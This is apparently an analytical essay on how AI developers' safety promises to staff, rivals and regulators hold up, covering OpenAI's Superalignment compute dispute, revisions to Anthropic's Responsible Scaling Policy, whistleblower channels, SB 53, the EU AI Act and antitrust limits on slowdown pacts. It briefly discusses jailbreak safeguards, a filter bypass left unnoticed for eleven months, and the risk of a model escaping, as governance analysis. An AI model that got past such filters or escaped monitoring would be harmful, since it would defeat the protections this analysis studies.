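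Scarce skills more clearly give staff leverage, because they can threaten to leave for rivals that would hire them at once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. But the staff used their leverage to bring back a leader, not to hold one to a safety promise. They also had a financial motive, since a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. A safety team of thirty can't make the same threat unless many colleagues from other teams join it.

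### What OpenAI promised in 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. This promise was very similar to the one in the worked example, and it failed within a year. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

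Part of the problem was that, according to Fortune's sources, nobody had told the team whether it would get an equal share of the computing power each year or most of it in the final year. The company's leaders could therefore refuse a request in 2024 without clearly breaking their promise. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that May. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Another former member quit for much the same reason, as Landymore notes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

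In the same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, and the agreements barred people from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

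The agreements harmed trust more than the missing computing power did. A company can run short of chips for innocent reasons, but it has no innocent reason to require people to keep an agreement's existence secret. The agreements also made it impossible to tell whether former employees who had said nothing were content or were protecting their savings.

That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about the risks of their companies' work. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details, though the agreements may have prevented them from giving more. Three months earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had described a government-commissioned report that found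 significant concern about safety among workers at several leading companies.

OpenAI has since set up an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across the whole company. Paul Christiano, a current member, used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He thinks AI development should probably slow down now, so at least one committee member is unlikely to dismiss a worried tester.

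The training pauses of 2026 and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence. Like Toyota's workers during the slump, OpenAI's staff have now seen leaders make a real sacrifice, though they may conclude only that leaders will wait when under close public scrutiny. Some complaints also continued after 2024. Landymore reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, before leaving OpenAI, accused the company in an internal message of turning his research team into a propaganda arm.

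### What staff said in 2026

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had led the safeguards research team. He wrote in his resignation letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore calls the letter painfully short of specifics, and it doesn't show whether leaders broke any promise to his team.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic training new models. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

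Yet Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He predicted that it would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He knew the incentives well, but he had been there for only four months, so he had few chances to see a deadline conflict with a safety test.

In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing anyway because they didn't expect anyone else to act responsibly. If he is right, OpenAI's safety staff have to convince colleagues that a danger is real, while Anthropic's have to persuade colleagues who already accept this that the danger is serious enough to justify falling behind competitors.

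Zarkesh describes the second problem from inside Anthropic. He believes that the company's leaders are sincere and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. But if staff think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can seem justified. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He says the company gave up safety policies because of competition, citing the dropped commitment to pause and the reversal of a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't store customers' data.

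Zarkesh's letter suggests that goodwill can weaken an informal contract. Employees who trust their leaders' intentions tend to excuse broken promises, so leaders lose little by breaking them. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much he had been rationalising until he left and talked to hundreds of people outside the company. He may have been just as open to influence from these new acquaintances, many of whom work on AI safety or for rival companies.

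Most complaints from 2026 differ from those of 2024. Leike said that his team lacked what it needed to do its job. Coxon and Zarkesh mainly object to the race, and could have done so even if Anthropic had kept every promise to its safety teams. Jeffrey Ladish, another former Anthropic employee, left because he thinks AI needs real government oversight, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These departures show that some staff disagree with their leaders' strategy, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a tester who finds a fault can expect her manager to act on it.

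The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* reports that after Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that it was "what we've all been saying". People at Anthropic evidently felt free to voice such fears to one another, but this doesn't show that leaders acted on them.

In November, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees feared that leaders would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Inc. Russia adds that some believed that leaders underestimated the risks. This is direct evidence that some employees doubt their leaders' promises. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us".

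Other staff are more positive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", although it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, Axios reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Even Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. None of them says outright that safety teams get all the time and computing power they need, but they probably wouldn't talk this way if they felt their work was pointless.

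Overwork could undermine cooperation even among people who trust each other. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes growing stress and burnout at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, which tests models before release. Its most concrete detail is that several people at the government institute went on sick leave because of stress. If testers inside companies are as tired, they have less time to follow up odd results, and more of them will leave.

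### Who speaks and who stays silent

Employees who resign in public are unusual. They feel strongly enough to give up a good job, and journalists seek out those with the most alarming things to say. People who stay have reasons to be positive, including their salaries and the discomfort of thinking that their work does harm. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

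Those interviews appear on frominside.ai, where the nonprofit Palisade Research has published videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and Ladish is the only speaker from Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Palisade acknowledges all this and had recorded 22 interviews in total. The videos can show why particular people stay or leave, but not how common those people's views are. Axios' two dozen sources have the same limitation, because a reporter could find that many worried people whether most of a company's staff were worried or only 1%.

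Financial interests don't show who is credible either. When Coxon criticised both companies, he had given up his Anthropic shares but still held shares in OpenAI. In November he called the OpenAI shares "blood money" and said he liked money, then pledged a few days later to donate their whole value to AI safety organisations. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he also said he wasn't sure leaving had been right, because he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. That doubt makes him more believable, since a campaigner would have had good reason to hide it.

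A good survey would avoid these problems, but the best-known one is not good. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. The survey comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency that gains publicity from a striking number. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82% could include people who kept quiet only about an exaggerated product demonstration. Without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and how many worked for frontier developers, it is impossible to tell whether the true figure for those companies is 20% or 90%.

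A better survey would ask all staff at several companies the same anonymous question every six months, such as whether they expect leaders to postpone a launch if tests are unfinished. An outside body would publish the response rates along with the answers. Even a company with a poor result could learn from the trend and from how answers differ between its safety and product teams.

### Promises that change every few weeks

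Anthropic's safety framework is detailed and public, which helps make its promises clear, but the company issued five versions of it between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Although most changes were small, an employee who read the framework in February and relied on memory in July could easily have been wrong about who sees which reports and what counts as a dangerous capability.

One revision closely resembles the misunderstanding about bonuses at First Boston. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and stricter rules apply to models that cross it. Internal discussions showed that the earlier wording had not settled whether the company has crossed the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without help from AI. Under version 3.4, the July revision, it has not, because the threshold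 is meant to capture runaway acceleration.

Anthropic did well to write down an answer, since staff might otherwise have discovered the disagreement during a launch. But the answer also makes the threshold harder to reach. Employees will see it as a clarification or a loosened promise depending on whether they already trust leaders, and they can't tell from the text alone which reading is right.

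Some of the framework's promises are also deliberately soft. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says that it will grade itself on them but that they are not hard commitments. This is an honest way to handle uncertain research, and it may encourage ambitious goals. But leaders can also miss a goal without breaking their word, which gives staff weaker grounds to object.

### Who sees the unredacted reports

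Anthropic writes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify those risks. Until July, company policy was to give the unredacted report to all employees with regular security clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to show it to at least 200 employees and give the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows.

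The explanation is reasonable, because each additional reader could leak a secret or have their computer hacked. But these readers are also a check on leaders, because they can object if the public version leaves out something important. For the most capable models, the policy can require the company to bring in an outside reviewer if such an omission is found.

Whether 200 readers are enough depends on how likely each one is to notice an omission and report it. If each reader has a 1% chance of doing so and readers act independently, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 18%, and the company would need about 2,000 readers to raise it to 86%. Readers don't really act independently, since colleagues share assumptions and may each expect somebody else to speak. Who chooses the 200 would also matter a good deal, because a group that includes sceptics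 from several teams would be a better check than one made up of senior managers.

### Where staff can take a complaint

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the company's safety framework anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer responsible for the framework and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and update the board on all reports every quarter. It must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

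Anthropic also promises that its contracts won't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that a non-disparagement clause exists. That rules out the kind of secret agreement that OpenAI used until 2024. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its framework, but not whether its decisions were wise.

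The channel covers only breaches of the framework, so a manager who cuts a test from two weeks to four days may not have breached anything. Staff also have less to report each time a company turns a firm commitment into a goal. A channel cannot help with a failure nobody has noticed, either. The faulty setting that let contractors' chats bypass Anthropic's bioweapon filters went unnoticed for eleven months, although nobody had any reason to hide it.

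Other companies have published less detail.

| Company | Ways to raise a safety concern | Freedom to criticise in public | Who could overrule executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anonymous or named reports, with a choice of recipients | Contracts may not block safety concerns | The board; a separate trust has some powers |
| OpenAI | Published policy and anonymous hotline | Exit terms that barred criticism ended in 2024 | Safety and Security Committee |
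| Google DeepMind | Google's general channels for staff | Little known | Unclear |
| Meta | Written policy, which the Future of Life Institute rates as reasonable | The company enforces a non-disparagement agreement | The board, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Little known | Little known | Little known |

The table compares only written rules, and writing them is only the first stage of adoption. Staff could report more bad news at a company with a modest policy and approachable managers than at one with an excellent policy that nobody uses.

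California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a legal minimum. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting them. These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The engineer in the earlier example, who happened to see an odd result a week before launch, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

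### Who can hold leaders to a promise

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, then see the decision and the internal criticism of it. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Both bodies must approve a risk report in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. This extra check is sensible because Zarkesh's letter suggests that Anthropic's staff and leaders find that argument especially persuasive.

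A board can enforce a promise only if it learns that it was broken, and outside researchers with access to the company may help with that. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR the same access as employees. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could still check a particular claim, such as whether testers finished before a launch, and their jobs don't depend on Anthropic's executives.

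Staff can punish leaders by leaving, going public or doing only what their job description requires, but each has drawbacks. Someone who resigns can no longer withhold cooperation, and if the people who care most about safety leave first, those who remain will be less inclined to object next time. Going public can have a large effect, as Coxon showed, but it works best for a general warning. An employee who wanted to reveal that leaders had cut a particular test would probably have to disclose confidential information. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he only said in public what researchers already said in private.

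Acting together is safer for each employee and harder for leaders to ignore. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. After Coxon's resignation, a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". The Straits Times reports that she encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. If the coalition could quickly tell thousands of employees that a company had broken a specific promise, leaders would have more to lose from breaking it. The coalition is too new to have a record of doing this.

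Leaders responded to the unrest in September. Some employees urged them to pause, and within days Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published his call for slower development four days after Coxon resigned, and said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The Hugging Face incident had already put both men under pressure, so it is hard to say how much their staff influenced them. But current employees evidently thought it safe to speak, since Hubinger, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind voiced their fears under their own names. That would have been surprising at OpenAI in early 2024.

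No similar protests by employees of xAI, Mistral or the leading Chinese developers are publicly known. Their staff may trust their leaders, worry less about AI or be afraid to speak out. Their silence doesn't necessarily mean trust, because OpenAI's former employees were also quiet while its secret exit agreements were in force.

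## Public commitments and rules that bind rivals

Leaders and staff who trust each other may still agree to cut a test short when a rival is about to launch. That decision will change only if the shortcut becomes less attractive. A company can promise publicly to complete the test, so that cutting it short would damage its reputation. It can also promise to complete the test if its rivals do the same. Or a government can require every company to complete the test.

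A public promise discourages safety shortcuts only at the company that made it. A company can avoid being the only careful one by making its promise conditional on what its rivals do, but then it has to know what they are doing. A rule applies to every company, provided someone enforces it. Anthropic has tried both kinds of promise since 2023 and now wants a rule as well, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case.

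### What Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

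Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped the promise would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage rivals to make similar promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how recruiting adds to this pressure. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. But if a safety practice attracts scarce researchers, the company can see a benefit without waiting for an accident that may never happen.

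The first version of Anthropic's promise allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, greatly widened this exception by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the promises were therefore conditional in principle, although the condition was in a footnote.

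Anthropic could also edit the policy. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but a policy binds a company only weakly if the company can narrow a requirement in the month it takes effect.

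### A goal within reach and one beyond it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, has described the work that the promise led to inside Anthropic. ASL-3 required the company's models to withstand jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) when the requests concerned chemical or biological weapons, which no single team could achieve. Researchers had to build filters, and product engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers without making those systems slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decided who should get an exemption. The company also had to make sure that partners offering its models on their own platforms ran the same filters.

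These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks the promise got them to work together because everyone knew that leaders had publicly committed the company to the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer also tracked the relevant decisions across departments. In the terms used earlier for informal contracts, the promise provided clarity as well as credibility. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without the promise, though he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. The coordination was incomplete, as the lapse on the contractors' platforms showed.

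The security half of ASL-3 went less well. Some staff thought that even engineers with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others had a lower standard in mind. The company concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements as a result.

The next level, ASL-4, would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought a model might well reach the capabilities that would require ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as drastic. The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the threshold was still far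 away.

The promise also began to distort the assessment of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to pause, so it was under great pressure to conclude that none had. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure.

This incentive can be strong. Suppose a pause costs a company $2 billion. If it goes ahead and the model is dangerous, the company loses $4 billion and everyone together loses $200 billion. A company that counts only its own losses will pause only if it thinks the model is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. If it counted everyone's losses, a 1% chance would be enough. The people who judge the probability also bear the cost of the pause, and the evidence is usually vague enough to support several answers.

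Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so his account is also a defence of it. His account fits what Repenning and Sterman found at the carmaker, where people kept up an effort that produced results within months but lost faith in one that took years. But the pressure he describes also suggests that people at Anthropic took the promise to pause seriously, since they would not have minded declaring that a model had crossed the line if they hadn't expected the company to keep its promise.

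### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It also dropped the promise to make a positive case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The most demanding safeguards, such as protection of the model weights against state-level attackers, moved into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

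In return, Anthropic added the risk reports and the roadmap of public goals described in the previous section. The reports also cover some models used only inside the company. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must use the report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs and to describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It must also acknowledge in the report when a model's risk is high in absolute terms.

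Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. The second reason was that the American government now put competitiveness ahead of safety. The third was that one company might be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place alone.

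These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will take the lead. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and adds that the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research, so its pause could make the world less safe. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument that a company may as well go ahead because its rivals are careless is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own model prevents almost nothing. But suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk that one of their own models escapes and causes a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%. If one company stops, the total falls to 7.8%, a drop nearly as large as the 2% risk that company was running. The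 argument is much weaker in this second case, and internal practices such as monitoring agents are mostly aimed at dangers of this kind.

The argument also assumes that rivals are close enough to take the lead. If a company is well ahead, its pause slows the most advanced work, at least until the others catch up. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, so if they all act on it, none pauses.

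### Three promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4, the July 2026 revision, contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it has to know about rivals |
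|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead | That no competitor will soon have such a model |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does | Who has or will soon have such a model, and whether every one of them can make a strong case for safety |
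| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | How well the safeguard works, and whether Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost |

The first promise requires Anthropic to know about models that rivals have not released and may not have finished training. Companies guard this information closely. A rival also has a commercial reason to seem further ahead than it is, and each exaggeration would make it easier for Anthropic to conclude that it had no clear lead.

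The second is even more demanding because it depends on every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence that its models are safe, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33%.

Neither of these two promises applies if Anthropic is in a close race and at least one rival is careless or secretive, which is the situation where race models predict the least care. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but that leaves the decision to its leaders' judgement when a pause would set the company back most.

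The third promise is easier to act on because Anthropic needs to learn about only one safeguard at one company, and developers often publish their methods. Williams and Freund think the promise could help raise safety standards and want other companies to copy it. But it covers only safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, and it doesn't require a delay, so it is least useful for slow tests before a launch.

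Karnofsky expects these promises to have little effect, good or bad. He sees them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, and says that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning or an invitation to pause too. If he is right, better information about rivals would help Anthropic judge its position but wouldn't get those companies to cooperate.

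Under some frameworks, a company's safeguards can depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures to the whole industry and says that the company's own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many others, or what would count as similar.

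OpenAI starts with a higher standard that it can lower, while Anthropic promises to raise a lower one. OpenAI's condition for lowering its standard is easier to check when the rival has released its model, because outsiders can then test the safeguards. But the condition also means that a single careless release can weaken protection at a more careful company. OpenAI must still be more protective than the rival, but that would allow very weak safeguards if the rival had none. Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company so much discretion that outsiders could hardly tell whether it had broken a promise.

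### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Critics say that some people took jobs at the company or defended it publicly because they believed it would stop if it had to, and that some of its own employees encouraged this belief when they described the policy. The critics accept that the footnote existed but say that Anthropic benefited from the impression of a stronger commitment and did little to correct it. In their view, a company that drops a promise as soon as keeping it might become expensive has shown that its other promises can't be relied on.

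This objection is especially damaging to conditional promises. A rival deciding whether to take a burdensome precaution along with Anthropic has to believe that Anthropic will do its part. Staff have to make the same judgement when leaders promise them time to test. The fact that the policy allowed the change doesn't help them much, because they need to predict whether the company will keep its promise when doing so is difficult.

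Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but became more positive. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which they had already thought unlikely. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote later, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in exchange. They prefer the third option because a promise that a company won't keep misleads everyone who relies on it.

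They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would have depended on rivals or cost much. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened theirs by July, although it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

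Announcing the change in February was probably better than announcing it the week before a launch, but that doesn't restore the lost trust. A company can do that only by giving up something important to it. Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. The critics were right that the written promise would not hold, but Anthropic, with this delay, and OpenAI, with its pauses, have slowed down without being bound to. Karnofsky had not expected such a policy to make any frontier developer slow down significantly.

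### How large a penalty would have to be

A legal rule adds an expected penalty to a company's calculation, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the first section's example, a test cost $10 million, saved the company $4 million and saved outsiders $60 million. The company would run the test if the expected penalty for skipping it were more than $6 million. A company with a close rival loses more by delaying, so the penalty has to be larger. In the two-firm example, it would have to exceed about a fifth of the prize for each firm to do better by being careful whatever its rival did.

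California's SB 53 falls well short of this. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if the state caught every violation, a company would save money by skipping the $10 million test and paying the fine, unless the state counted many violations or the company lost much more from bad publicity.

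The law mainly turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, which helps if a company quietly ignores its own framework. But each company writes its own framework and now has a legal reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. It says this keeps the policy focused on the most important risks. thezvi takes the separation as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and another that they mean. Either way, Anthropic could break a promise in the more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy without violating the law.

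Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, so a $10 million safety test would be worthwhile if it removed a 2% chance of that fine. The Act applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based, which makes it harder for a careless rival to gain an advantage there.

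The Act is less certain to cover practices inside a company. It doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A model that only employees use might therefore fall outside it, even though the Hugging Face incident happened during that kind of work. The Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, calls for a broader assessment of risk. But a fine based on turnover deters a company only if the Commission can discover what happened, and it depends heavily on the company's own reports.

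### Audits and insurance

Audits make violations more likely to be discovered, so a moderate fine can deter more effectively. They work only if the auditor is free to report problems. For external reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic's policy rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company and reviewers with close personal ties to its employees. Under the policy, reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. These conditions are sensible, but few organisations have both the expertise and that degree of independence.

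Mandatory insurance would address a different weakness. A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against the part it couldn't pay anyway, so the law would have to require it. American nuclear power plants have operated under a similar requirement since 1957. Insurance would replace a distant, uncertain loss with an annual premium, and if the premium were lower for safer companies, managers would see the benefit of prevention in that year's budget. For example, if testing lowered the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1% per release, it would save the insurer an average of $5 million per release, and the insurer could offer a company that tests a premium up to $5 million lower.

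To set a premium that rewards testing, an insurer would need to know how much testing reduces the risk. Ten releases without an accident would be almost no evidence of this, and even an insurer that covered all the leading developers would have few serious accidents to learn from. If it charged everyone the same premium, a careful company would gain nothing, and a careless one could rely on the insurer to pay for part of the damage. Insurance would therefore be most useful for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from AI agents breaking into computer systems, and least useful for disasters larger than any policy would cover.

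### The legal risk of slowing down together

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by two leading developers to delay their next models could hurt customers in the same way as an agreement to limit production. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei said some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was offering companies legal advice about the problem.

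Some kinds of cooperation between AI companies carry more antitrust risk than others. Companies that share a method for testing whether a model can be jailbroken can still compete on price, quality and release dates. An agreement on release dates would do more to relieve the pressure on testers, because a company would no longer fall behind its rivals by delaying a release for safety tests. But competition authorities have the most reason to stop this kind of agreement, since it ends competition on release dates. A government rule largely avoids this problem because each company can comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

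So far the American government has preferred an agreement without legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models, have a separate internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

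The accord might still change behaviour by clarifying what a responsible company does. A board without such a committee now has to explain why. But the accord doesn't assure a company that its rivals are complying, so a firm that expects others to cheat has the same reason to cut its tests as before.

### What employees and Amodei asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for preventing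 any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording.

The companies' support for the letter makes it weaker evidence of a conflict between staff and leaders, but stronger evidence that competition makes it harder to slow down. People who know their company's position well, from researchers to senior executives, agreed that it would be easier to slow down if their rivals had to as well. They may also have found it convenient to ask for something that only governments could provide.

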